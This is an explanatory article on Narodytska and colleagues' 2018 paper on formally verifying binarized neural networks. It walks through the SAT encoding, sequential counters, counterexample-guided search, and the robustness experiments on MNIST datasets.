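# "Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks" (Narodytska et al., AAAI 2018)

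## What problem does the paper address?

A neural network that classifies images takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label, such as the digit in a scan of handwriting. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification on every input, including untested ones. Engineers have long applied it to chips and software, and *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* applies it to one family of neural networks. Its authors are Nina Narodytska, Leonid Ryzhyk and Mooly Sagiv of VMware Research, Shiva Kasiviswanathan of Amazon, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales and the Australian research body Data61. They posted it in September 2017 and published it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in February 2018.

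The paper studies binarized neural networks (BNNs), whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the values that neurons pass to one another) almost all equal −1 or +1. Narodytska and colleagues translate such a network into a Boolean (true/false) formula and add a description of what would count as a failure. A SAT solver, an existing type of program, then either finds an input that causes the failure or proves that there is none. The researchers call the translation "the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network", though Cheng and colleagues independently arrived at a similar encoding and posted it a month later. Narodytska (2018) explains in a short follow-up, *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks*, that "exact" means the formula's solutions are precisely the network's input-output pairs.

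### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The paper focuses mainly on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make the network give a wrong label. Someone who can tamper with inputs could use one to evade a fraud or malware detector, or to make a self-driving car misread a traffic sign. Researchers search for these perturbations with programs called attacks. The most common kind calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error fastest, then changes the image slightly in that direction, once or repeatedly.

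A successful attack shows that the network is not robust, because the altered image can be inspected, but a failed attack shows very little, because robustness is a claim about every permitted change. If each pixel of a 784-pixel image can go up one grey level, go down one, or stay the same, there are up to 3^784 possible images, roughly 10^374, and an attack tries only a tiny number of them. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) call the step from "the attack found nothing" to "the model is robust" invalid for this reason, since a failed heuristic search does not prove a claim about all inputs.

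Researchers have made this mistake in practice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient, which attackers use to search for adversarial images, uninformative. Attacks that worked around this could still find such images. BNNs are also prone to looking more robust than they are. Gupta and Ajanthan, in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020), found that standard attacks often failed on BNNs because the gradients were almost zero. Rescaling the network's final scores, which changes no label, let the attacks succeed nearly every time.

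A proof of robustness is easier to refute than a reported accuracy under attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains that a single counterexample within the stated limits refutes the proof, whereas the reported accuracy already allows for individual failures.

### SAT and exact verification

A Boolean variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a list of literals joined by "or". A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a list of clauses joined by "and". The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of values for the variables makes the formula true. A SAT solver finds such a choice or proves that none exists.

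Take two variables, p and q, and a small device that outputs true when p is true or q is false. In symbols its output is (p ∨ ¬q), where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Suppose an engineer believes that the device never outputs true while p is false. To check this she writes down the failure, namely that the output is true *and* p is false, with ∧ for "and":

(p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (¬p)

The second clause forces p to be false. Now only ¬q can satisfy the first clause, so q must be false as well. The solver returns p = false, q = false, and on that input the device does output true, so the engineer was wrong. She retreats to a weaker claim: the device never outputs true while p is false and q is true. The failure formula gains a clause:

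(p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (¬p) ∧ (q)

The first two clauses still force q to be false, but the third requires it to be true, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This proves the weaker claim. Narodytska and colleagues verify a network the same way, with the network in place of the device and a wrong label in place of the unwanted output.

In this example, every step followed from the one before. On larger formulas, a solver has to guess. It picks a value for a variable and works out the consequences. If these lead to a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. Every known method can take exponential time in the worst case, but good heuristics let solvers handle industrial-size problems (Jia and Rinard, 2020, *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*).

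This kind of verification is exact, meaning that given enough time, it either proves the property or returns a true counterexample. Many other verifiers are faster but don't guarantee a true counterexample when the proof fails. They analyze a simplified network that allows everything the real one can do and some things it cannot. If the simplified network is safe, so is the real one. If it is unsafe, the failure may come from the simplification, so the real network could still be safe.

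An exact verifier's results hold for the network as modelled, which may differ from the network as it runs. Most networks use floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds at each step, but their verifiers usually assume ideal arithmetic or account for the rounding only loosely. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports a digit-reading network with 98.11% accuracy at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another, and finds that current verifiers failed to cover all the ways such networks can run. Jia and Rinard argue that BNNs largely avoid the problem, because adding −1s and +1s gives whole numbers and needs no rounding.

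### Inside a binarized network

Narodytska and colleagues describe a BNN as a chain of blocks. Each internal block takes a list of ±1 values and produces another in three steps.

1. The linear layer computes, for each neuron i, a weighted sum yᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ. Here x is the block's input and aᵢ is the neuron's list of weights, each −1 or +1. The sum therefore adds some inputs and subtracts the rest. The bias bᵢ is an ordinary real number.
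2. Batch normalization shifts and rescales the sum: zᵢ = αᵢ(yᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ + γᵢ. The mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ come from training, as do the adjustable constants αᵢ and γᵢ. All four stay fixed once training ends.
3. The sign function outputs +1 if zᵢ is zero or more, and −1 otherwise.

An example block in the paper has two inputs, p and q, and one neuron. Its weights are 1 and −1, and its constants are b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The block behaves as follows.

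| p | q | After the linear layer | After batch normalization | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.076 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.196 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2.5 | −0.044 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.076 | +1 |

If +1 means true and −1 means false, this neuron computes the same function as the device from the SAT example, outputting true when p is true or q is false. The fractional constants affect the output only by determining which rows fall below zero. A neuron with hundreds of inputs has far too many rows to list, so turning it into clauses takes more work, but it is still a true/false function of true/false inputs.

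The last block, which is simpler, applies one more linear layer with ±1 weights to compute a score for each label, then picks the label with the largest score. The input image consists of whole-number pixel values, which can be written in binary. The linear layers may also be convolutions, the sliding filters common in image recognition, because convolution is a linear operation.

Engineers wanted neural networks that fit on phones and embedded devices, where memory and battery power are scarce. A ±1 weight needs one bit instead of the standard 32, which reduces memory use by a factor of up to 32, according to the survey *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025). Arithmetic is also simpler. The product of two ±1 values is +1 exactly when they are equal, so a chip can compare bits instead of multiplying. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara et al., 2016), which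 introduced the design, reports that a digit-reading BNN ran seven times faster with a purpose-built routine for graphics chips than with an unoptimized one, with no loss of accuracy. The savings depend on the hardware. According to the same survey, most conventional embedded platforms have no native arithmetic below eight bits, though some newer microcontrollers do. Edge devices remain a goal of recent work such as *BEP* (2025), a method for training these networks with binary error signals.

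### Three properties

Narodytska and colleagues define three properties that someone might want to prove about a network. They write formulas for all three but run experiments only on robustness for single images.

**Robustness on one image.** F(x) is the label that network F gives to image x, and ℓₓ is the correct label. A perturbation τ is a list of changes, one for each pixel, and its L∞ norm, ‖τ‖∞, is the size of the largest change. The network is ε-robust on x if no τ with ‖τ‖∞ ≤ ε makes F(x + τ) ≠ ℓₓ. An attacker may therefore alter every pixel, as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. Because the definition uses the correct label, a network that misclassifies x without any perturbation is not ε-robust on x.

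This robustness property is local, so a proof for one picture of a 7 does not apply to another. In her follow-up paper, Narodytska contrasts it with global robustness, which requires robustness at every valid input. She describes the local property as much weaker but feasible to check on small realistic inputs.

Adding the same faint pattern to many images can make a network mislabel most of them. For a set S of images and a fraction ρ, a network is **universally robust** if no single perturbation τ within the limit ε makes it mislabel ρ|S| or more of the images. With 100 images and ρ = 0.8, every permitted perturbation must leave at least 21 images correctly labelled. Such a network can still fail the first property on all 100 images, because each image may need a different perturbation.

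**Equivalence.** Two networks F₁ and F₂ are equivalent if F₁(x) = F₂(x) for every valid input x, whether or not that output is correct.

The authors have two uses for equivalence checking in mind. The first is to check a network that has been altered. Engineers routinely shrink trained networks to run on small devices, and faults or tampering can also change a network. An equivalence check would either prove that the alteration changed no label or produce an image that the two versions label differently. The second use is to check whether the order of preprocessing steps matters. Suppose a system rotates and blurs each image before classifying it. Let F₁ be the network with rotation first and F₂ the same network with blurring first. If F₁ and F₂ are equivalent, the order does not matter.

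Requiring two networks to agree on every valid input is a strict standard for compressed networks, because valid inputs include images that look like static, which no camera will ever produce. A smaller network that works well in practice could easily fail because of a single disagreement on such an image. In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey from a few months later, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) allow a looser version in which the two outputs need only be close. They saw practical value in proving equivalence, since a device could then save memory and energy by running the smaller network. The only work on equivalence they found was the 2017 paper itself.

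### Verification in 2017

At the time, methods for proving properties of neural networks could handle only very small networks. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella began this line of research in 2010 with networks whose neurons respond along a smooth S-shaped curve. They replaced the curve with straight segments and passed the result to a solver. Narodytska and colleagues say this method could handle about 20 hidden neurons (those between input and output). The first case study used a network with only three hidden neurons to predict the position of a robot arm. decomposition.al's *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) describes this network and notes that a beginner's tutorial of the time already used tens or hundreds of neurons per layer.

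The most prominent advance before the BNN paper was *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It handles networks built from ReLUs, neurons that pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each ReLU is in one of two states, so a naive search over n of them may have to consider 2ⁿ cases. Reluplex adapts a standard algorithm for linear programming to put off most of those choices. It was tested on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, whereas an image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs. Narodytska and colleagues give the number of inputs as seven, but two of those select which of the 45 networks to use. Even for networks this small, one property of one network took 180,288 seconds to prove, a little over two days.

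Narodytska and colleagues also distinguished complete searches, which can prove that no adversarial perturbation exists, from incomplete ones, which cannot. To their knowledge, the only complete method before theirs was to write the network as a mixed integer linear program, a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. They listed Reluplex among the incomplete methods, which seems inaccurate. If Reluplex reports that a query has no solution, then no adversarial input exists within the limits, subject to rounding error in the implementation, which Katz and colleagues acknowledge.

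The stronger objection to Reluplex was that it is built around the ReLU, which BNNs don't use. A BNN's neurons jump from −1 to +1 at a threshold, and Jia and Rinard observe that the verifiers for real-valued networks could not handle that jump.

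## How does a binarized network become a Boolean formula?

Narodytska and colleagues build the formula in three stages. They first encode the network as a mixed integer linear program (MILP), then remove the real-valued variables to get an integer linear program (ILP), and finally rewrite the ILP in conjunctive normal form (CNF). All three encodings describe the same network, and the authors later compare the ILP and CNF versions in their experiments.

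### Getting rid of the real numbers

The MILP copies the steps of a block one by one. Each neuron gets a real variable y for its weighted sum, a real variable z for the result of batch normalization, and a variable v for its output. The first two steps are already linear equations. The sign function is harder, because it contains an "if". Linear programs have no "if", so the researchers use a standard substitute called the big-M trick. Let t be 1 when the output is +1 and 0 when it is −1, and let M be a number larger than z can ever get in either direction. Then write

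z ≥ −M(1 − t) and z < Mt.

When t = 1, these constraints reduce to z ≥ 0, because z < M always holds. When t = 0, they reduce to z < 0, because z ≥ −M always holds.

The ILP drops y and z by substituting their definitions into the sign test. The neuron outputs +1 exactly when

(α/σ)(⟨a, x⟩ + b − μ) + γ ≥ 0.

The paper assumes that σ is positive. If α is positive too, the inequality rearranges to

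⟨a, x⟩ ≥ −(σ/α)γ + μ − b.

Everything on the right is a constant, usually a fraction. The left side adds up +1s and −1s, so it is always a whole number. A whole number is at least 3.2 exactly when it is at least 4, so rounding the right side up never changes the neuron's output. The threshold becomes

C = ⌈−(σ/α)γ + μ − b⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means "round up".

The two-input neuron from the previous section has weights 1 and −1, with b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The right side is −1.667 − 0.1 + 0.5 = −1.267, so C = −1. The neuron should therefore output +1 whenever p − q ≥ −1. The table compares this test with the original arithmetic.

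| p | q | p − q | Is p − q ≥ −1? | Original z | Original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | yes | 0.076 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | yes | 0.196 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | no | −0.044 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | yes | 0.076 | +1 |

When α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs +1 when the sum is *at most* the threshold, which must be rounded down. The 2017 paper changes the rounding but not the inequality, which gives wrong answers if taken literally. If the same neuron had α = −0.12, its threshold would be 2.067, which rounds down to 2. Since p − q never exceeds 2, the neuron would always output +1, as it does in the original arithmetic. With the inequality unreversed, the formula would give +1 only for p = +1, q = −1, and would be wrong on the other three inputs. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang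 and colleagues, 2020) writes out the reversed inequality, and Jia and Rinard flip both the rounding and the comparison. If α is zero, the output depends only on the sign of γ.

### From a sum to a count

The next step is to turn a sum of ±1s into a count of true literals. Each input adds +1 to the sum if it matches its weight and −1 if it doesn't. If k of the n inputs match, the sum is k − (n − k) = 2k − n. This reaches C exactly when k is at least

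D = ⌈(n + C)/2⌉.

The paper derives the same number in more steps, by replacing each ±1 variable x with 2x′ − 1, where x′ is 0 or 1.

The condition "input j matches its weight" is a literal lⱼ, which is xⱼ if the weight is +1 and ¬xⱼ if the weight is −1. So the neuron's output v is true exactly when at least D of the literals l₁, …, lₙ are true. This is a reified cardinality constraint. "Cardinality" refers to counting the true literals, and "reified" means that the constraint may or may not hold, with v indicating whether it does.

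For the two-input neuron, n = 2 and C = −1, so D = ⌈0.5⌉ = 1. At least one of p and ¬q must be true, so the formula is p ∨ ¬q.

A single whole number, D, now replaces all five real constants. Only the values of D from 0 (always true) to n + 1 (never true) give different behaviour, so neurons with very different constants can compute the same function. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a neuron with weights 1, 1, 1 and b = −2, α = 0.8, μ = −0.37, σ = 1 and γ = 2, which outputs +1 when at least two of its three inputs are true.

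A convolutional layer works the same way. Each position of the filter gives one constraint, and n is the size of the filter.

### Writing a count in clauses

Narodytska et al. give the example of a three-input neuron with weights 1, −1, 1 and b = 0, α = 0.1, μ = 1, σ = 1 and γ = 0.1. Here C = 0 and D = ⌈3/2⌉ = 2, so the neuron outputs true when at least two of x₀, ¬x₁ and x₂ are true.

With three literals, one could require every pair to contain a true one, which takes three clauses. This gets out of hand quickly. To require at least 50 true literals out of 100, every group of 51 needs its own clause, and there are about 10²⁹ such groups. A sequential counter, which Sinz introduced in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints* (2005), avoids this by going through the literals in order and keeping a running count in extra variables. The variable r(i, j) is true when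 at least j of the first i literals are true. For the three-input neuron, the counter is:

- r(1,1) ⇔ x₀
- r(1,2) is false
- r(2,1) ⇔ ¬x₁ ∨ r(1,1)
- r(2,2) ⇔ (¬x₁ ∧ r(1,1)) ∨ r(1,2)
- r(3,1) ⇔ x₂ ∨ r(2,1)
- r(3,2) ⇔ (x₂ ∧ r(2,1)) ∨ r(2,2)
- v ⇔ r(3,2)

The symbol ⇔ means "is true exactly when". The line for r(3,2), for example, covers the two ways that at least two of three literals can be true. Either x₂ is true and so is at least one of the two earlier literals, or both earlier literals are true.

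Suppose all three inputs are true. The count then develops as follows.

| Literal | Value | At least one so far? | At least two so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | true | yes | no |
| ¬x₁ | false | yes | no |
| x₂ | true | yes | yes |

The neuron outputs true. This matches the original arithmetic, where the weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and z is 0.1, so the output is +1.

Each line of the counter turns into a few clauses. The line for r(3,2) becomes four:

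1. ¬x₂ ∨ ¬r(2,1) ∨ r(3,2)
2. ¬r(2,2) ∨ r(3,2)
3. ¬r(3,2) ∨ x₂ ∨ r(2,2)
4. ¬r(3,2) ∨ r(2,1) ∨ r(2,2)

Clauses 1 and 2 make r(3,2) true if the count has reached two, and clauses 3 and 4 make it false otherwise.

The paper's first draft, from September 2017, defined the count using only the clauses that push it up. Narodytska and colleagues took these from Sinz, who was encoding "at most k of these are true". One direction is enough for that constraint, because a count that is too high can only make the limit harder to meet. A neuron needs both directions, because its output feeds into other neurons, where a wrong "true" can be as harmful as a wrong "false". With the draft's clauses, a solver could set x₀ and x₁ to true and x₂ to false, so that only one literal is true, and still set r(3,2) to true. It could then report a counterexample that the real network classifies correctly. The draft also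 kept Sinz's clauses that forbid the count from exceeding the limit. In the three-input neuron, these rule out the input on which all three literals are true, so a solver could miss a real counterexample.

The revised version has the two-way counter shown above. Its results table is identical to the draft's, so the mistake was probably in the write-up, not the code.

Another advantage of the two-way counter is that each input to the network corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula, because the inputs determine every r(i, j). Wynn (2018), in *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver*, points out that the usual encodings, including Sinz's, allow many settings of the extra variables for a single solution of the constraint. The difference matters to someone counting counterexamples, but not much to someone looking for just one.

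### How large the formula gets

A counter over n literals records, at each of n positions, whether the count so far has reached 1, 2, and so on up to D. It can stop at D because any higher count gives the same neuron output. This takes n × D extra variables, each with at most four clauses. A neuron with 100 inputs and D = 50 needs about 5,000 variables and 20,000 clauses, and a layer of 100 such neurons needs about half a million variables. Some of these variables are unnecessary (r(1,2) is always false, and nothing uses r(3,1)), but removing them doesn't change how fast the counter grows with n. D tends to be around half of n when the threshold C is near zero, so doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the size of the counter.

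Some encodings are more compact than the sequential counter, but a smaller formula isn't always easier to solve. Cardinality networks, which Baluta and colleagues used, sort the literals instead of counting them one at a time. According to Jia and Rinard, they need on the order of n log² D variables and clauses. Wynn compared three encodings, including one based on sorting, on a range of combinatorial problems and found that the sequential counter was the fastest.

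Nearly all the constraints in the formula have the same "exactly when" form as the neuron's, which also makes the formula harder to solve, as Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues explain. Suppose the solver has set x₀ to false in the three-input neuron. If the neuron's output were already set to true, the solver could immediately infer that x₁ is false and x₂ is true. But the output usually hasn't been set yet, so every combination of x₁ and x₂ is still possible and the solver has to pick a value to try.

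### Pixels and labels

The counters work on ±1 values, while pixel values typically run from 0 to 255, so the networks in the paper's experiments first turn each pixel into +1 or −1 using batch normalization and a sign function. Writing the pixel values in binary wouldn't be enough, because binary digits have different weights (1, 2, 4 and so on) and a counter counts all its inputs equally.

This also simplifies the perturbations. Suppose that a pixel becomes +1 if its value is 128 or more, and that an attacker can change the value by up to 3. A pixel with value 100 always stays at −1, so it can be a constant in the formula. A pixel with value 126 can become −1 or +1, so it is a free variable. In their appendix, Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues describe this procedure and how to convert the solver's solution back into pixel values. If the solver assigns +1 to a free pixel, the end of the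 permitted range that produces +1 is a suitable pixel value.

Jia and Rinard found another solution that keeps more of the information in the image. If a pixel can take the values 129, 130 and 131, they write it as 129 + t₁ + t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are each 0 or 1. Both variables have equal weight, so a counter can handle them. An extra clause, t₁ ∨ ¬t₂, rules out t₁ = 0, t₂ = 1, so that there is only one way to write 130.

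At the other end of the network, the output block gives label i the score wᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ. The formula doesn't need the scores themselves, only their order. For each pair of labels, a variable dᵢⱼ is true exactly when wᵢ ≥ wⱼ, or in other words when

⟨aᵢ − aⱼ, x⟩ ≥ bⱼ − bᵢ.

When two scores are compared, inputs with the same weight in both cancel out, and the rest count double. Dividing by two leaves a sum of ±1 terms and a threshold that can be rounded up to an integer, so each comparison is another reified cardinality constraint.

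The paper's example has two inputs, p and q, and two labels with scores w₁ = p − q − 0.5 and w₂ = −p + q + 0.2. Label 1 wins if 2p − 2q ≥ 0.7, or p − q ≥ 0.35, which rounds up to p − q ≥ 1. With n = 2 and C = 1, D is ⌈1.5⌉ = 2, so both p and ¬q must be true. This matches the original scores, which are 1.5 and −1.8 when p = +1 and q = −1. Label 2 scores higher for every other input.

A label is the network's answer if it wins all its comparisons with the other labels. The paper assumes that there are no ties, since two tied labels would both qualify. *BDD4BNN* (2021) counts s − 1 comparisons for each of the s labels, or s(s − 1) in total, which is 90 for the ten digits. Checking robustness for the digits takes only nine comparisons, because the check only needs to determine whether the correct label loses to any other label.

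### The three property formulas

The formula for the whole network, BNN(x, o), joins the formulas for its blocks with "and", where x is the input and o is the output label. Checking a property means adding a formula that describes a violation of that property.

**Robustness.** For an image x with correct label ℓₓ, the formula is

(every τᵢ is between −ε and ε) ∧ (every xᵢ + τᵢ is a valid pixel value) ∧ BNN(x + τ, o) ∧ (o ≠ ℓₓ).

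The image x is fixed, and the solver searches for the perturbation τ. The second condition keeps the perturbed pixels within the valid range of values. The encoding also works for other linear limits on τ, such as a limit on the total change across all pixels.

**Universal robustness.** The formula contains one copy of the robustness formula for each image in the set S, all with the same τ. A variable qᵢ is true exactly when the copy for image i holds, that is, when τ makes the network mislabel that image. Another cardinality constraint requires at least ρ|S| of the qᵢ to be true. The formula is around 100 times as large for 100 images as for one.

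**Equivalence.** This formula contains two networks with the same input:

(every xᵢ is a valid pixel value) ∧ BNN₁(x, o₁) ∧ BNN₂(x, o₂) ∧ (o₁ ≠ o₂).

The solver has to consider every possible image, because there is no starting image or ε to limit the search. For 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each, that is about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. Checking whether the order of preprocessing steps matters would also require encoding the steps themselves, such as rotation and blurring, in the formula. The paper doesn't describe how to do this.

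| Property | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The solution contains a perturbation that makes the network mislabel this image | The network is ε-robust on this image |
| Universal robustness | A single perturbation makes the network mislabel at least ρ\|S\| of the images | No permitted perturbation does so |
| Equivalence | The solution contains an image that the two networks label differently | The networks give the same label on every valid image |

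If the solver runs out of time, the question stays open.

### What "exact" covers

The translation substitutes the definitions, rounds the thresholds, replaces sums with counts and writes the counts in clauses. Each step preserves the network's behaviour, so the formula's solutions are exactly the network's input-output pairs. Narodytska and colleagues contrast this with a 2016 method by Bastani and colleagues, which also described robustness as a system of constraints but then approximated the system to make it solvable.

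The guarantee applies to the trained network as modelled, regardless of how it was trained or how accurate it is. It doesn't establish whether ε is a sensible limit or whether an attacker would stay within it. For example, rotating an image slightly may change many pixels by far more than ε, and a proof of ε-robustness doesn't cover such changes.

Batch normalization can make a device's output differ from the model's. If the device computes z with floating-point numbers and z is extremely close to zero, a rounding error could flip its sign and change the neuron's output. This isn't a risk in the two-input example, because z is always at least 0.044 away from zero. A device could avoid the problem by storing the whole number C and comparing the sum with it.

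An exact formula also doesn't protect against bugs in the software that writes or solves it. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver that produces a proof for a separate program to check. While developing the checking process, they found a bug in their solver's handling of these neuron constraints. Running the network on a counterexample is an easy way to check it, but anyone relying on an answer of "unsatisfiable" has to trust the solver or check its proof.

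## How was the formula searched, and what did the experiments show?

The simplest way to check robustness is to give the whole formula to a SAT solver. Narodytska and colleagues did this, but they also tried a method that uses the network's structure. Each block passes only a list of ±1 values to the next, so cutting the formula after the first block leaves two parts that share very few variables. In the networks they tested, the two parts shared 200 of about 1.4 million variables.

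### Counterexample-guided search

The researchers call their method counterexample-guided search (CEG). To check robustness on one image, it splits the formula in two:

- The **generator** formula contains the limits on the perturbation and the first block. Each solution is a permitted perturbation together with the first-block outputs that it causes.
- The **verifier** formula contains the remaining blocks and the requirement that the label be wrong. Its solutions show which first-block outputs lead to a wrong label.

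An adversarial perturbation has to satisfy both formulas. The search for one goes as follows.

1. The solver finds a solution of the generator formula, which consists of a perturbation τ and a list of first-block outputs ŷ.
2. The solver looks for a solution of the verifier formula with the first-block outputs fixed to ŷ. If there is one, τ makes the network give a wrong label, and the search ends.
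3. If there isn't one, the solver identifies a set of values in ŷ that already rules out a wrong label. It adds a clause to the generator formula that excludes every list containing those values, then returns to step 1.

If the generator formula runs out of solutions, no permitted perturbation works and the network is ε-robust on the image.

Step 2 is as easy as running the rest of the network once, because ŷ determines everything that happens in the later blocks. Step 3 makes the method practical, because without it each failure would exclude only one of 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) lists.

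For step 3, the researchers used a feature of SAT solvers called assumptions, which temporarily fix the values of some variables. If the formula then has no solution, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the assumptions that is enough to cause the contradiction.

Take a first block with only four outputs, y₁ to y₄, which have 16 possible combinations. Suppose that the rest of the network gives the correct label whenever at least two of y₁, ¬y₂, y₃ and y₄ are true. The search might then go like this:

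| Round | Proposed y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄ | Label | Core | New clause | Lists left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true, false, true, false | correct | y₁ true, y₃ true | ¬y₁ ∨ ¬y₃ | 12 |
| 2 | true, false, false, false | correct | y₁ true, y₂ false | ¬y₁ ∨ y₂ | 10 |
| 3 | true, true, false, false | wrong | none | none | search ends |

In round 1, the values of y₁ and y₃ guarantee the correct label whatever y₂ and y₄ are, so one clause removes four of the 16 lists. The second clause also covers four lists, two of which the first had already removed. In round 3, the search finds an adversarial perturbation.

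If no permitted perturbation could make y₁ false or y₂ true, the first two rounds could go the same way, but the second clause would exclude everything the generator formula allows. The search would then end with a proof of robustness.

### Why the search gives the right answer

The paper describes the core as a Craig interpolant. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that A and B share. In round 1, A is the statement that the first-block outputs equal the proposed list, and B is the verifier formula. The interpolant is y₁ ∧ y₃, and the new clause is its negation.

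The paper words this slightly differently, taking the whole generator formula as A, but this can't be meant literally. Anything that follows from the generator formula is true of every permitted perturbation, so negating it would exclude all of them, and the search would always report robustness after one failure. The procedure works if A is the proposed list, which is also what the core provides.

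The search always ends, because there are finitely many lists and each round excludes at least the one just proposed. It never excludes a list that leads to a wrong label, because it excludes only lists that contain the core's values, and those values are enough to rule out a wrong label. Therefore, if no remaining list satisfies the generator formula, the network is robust, and any perturbation the search finds is a true counterexample.

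However, the number of rounds could be enormous. A core of k values excludes one in every 2ᵏ lists, so a core of 10 values excludes about one in a thousand, and a core of 100 about one in 10³⁰. Solvers don't necessarily return the smallest possible core, and the researchers used whichever core the solver returned.

A plain SAT solver also learns clauses from its failures, but these can involve any variable in the formula, including the running counts inside a single neuron. The clauses that CEG adds to the generator formula involve only the first block's outputs. The researchers split the network once, after the first block, but they note that the same approach would work with a split after any block.

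### Networks and images

The experiments used three sets of handwritten digits. MNIST is a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. MNIST-rot contains digits rotated by random angles, and MNIST-back-image places each digit on a patch of a black-and-white picture. The networks correctly labelled 95.7% of the images in MNIST, 71% in MNIST-rot and 70% in MNIST-back-image.

Each network had four internal blocks with 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, followed by an output block that gave each digit a score. In total, each network had 500 hidden neurons and about 198,000 weights. Every neuron was connected to all the outputs of the previous block, so the experiments did not cover convolutional networks.

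The researchers say that binarizing the pixels lowered accuracy by less than one percent. Narodytska (2018) lists this step among "few simplifications" in a talk on the work, *Formal Analysis of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*. Binarizing makes the search easier by turning many pixels into constants, but a change of one grey level can then have the same effect on the first block as turning a pixel from black to white.

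For each dataset, the researchers randomly picked 20 correctly labelled test images of each digit, or 200 in total. They tested each image with ε equal to 1, 3 and 5 grey levels. Five levels is about 2% of the usual range from black to white. Each check had a time limit of 300 seconds.

To save time, the search began with the half of the pixels that most influenced the network's output, according to a standard measure called a saliency map. If it found a successful perturbation of these pixels, no further search was needed. Otherwise, it started again with all the pixels.

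### The size of the formulas

The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, or about 2,800 variables and 10,000 clauses per hidden neuron. The largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. Yang and colleagues describe formulas of this size as a serious challenge for existing SAT solvers.

The formulas would have been much larger if every pixel had been free to change. A sequential counter over 784 inputs with a threshold of half that number needs about 307,000 variables, so the counters for the first block's 200 neurons alone could have needed around 60 million. The actual formulas were so much smaller that most pixels were probably constants. Narodytska and colleagues say that the size depended on the pixel values as well as the neurons' thresholds.

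Larger formulas weren't necessarily harder to solve. MNIST-rot had the largest formulas, with about 7 million clauses on average, but its images were the easiest to perturb. MNIST-back-image had the smallest, with about 3 million, and its images were the hardest to perturb. A solver can stop once it finds one successful perturbation, but to prove robustness it has to rule out all of them.

### Comparing the three methods

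The researchers compared CEG with two other methods. One gave the whole CNF formula to the SAT solver Glucose, and the other gave the integer linear program (ILP) to the solver SCIP. CEG used the same CNF encoding as the plain SAT method. The table shows how many of the 200 images each method solved, either by finding an adversarial perturbation or by proving that none existed. Brackets give the mean time in seconds for the solved images.

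| Dataset | ε | ILP | Plain SAT | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 130 (31.5) | 180 (77.3) | 171 (34.1) |
| MNIST | 3 | 148 (29.0) | 187 (77.6) | 181 (35.1) |
| MNIST | 5 | 165 (29.1) | 191 (79.5) | 188 (36.3) |
| MNIST-rot | 1 | 125 (10.9) | 179 (57.4) | 197 (13.5) |
| MNIST-rot | 3 | 155 (9.3) | 193 (61.5) | 198 (13.7) |
| MNIST-rot | 5 | 170 (11.3) | 196 (62.7) | 198 (13.7) |
| MNIST-back-image | 1 | 143 (40.8) | 191 (18.3) | 191 (12.8) |
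| MNIST-back-image | 3 | 67 (52.7) | 107 (43.8) | 119 (44.6) |
| MNIST-back-image | 5 | 70 (53.8) | 104 (48.8) | 116 (47.4) |

Both SAT-based methods solved more images than ILP in every row of the results table. The paper reports that ILP solved "up to 30% fewer" images, but the gap was sometimes wider. On MNIST-rot with ε = 1, for example, ILP solved 125 images, 37% fewer than the 197 CEG solved. A better ILP solver might have closed some of the gap. But when Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues later used CPLEX, a commercial ILP solver, on networks designed to be easier to verify, SAT still solved more cases.

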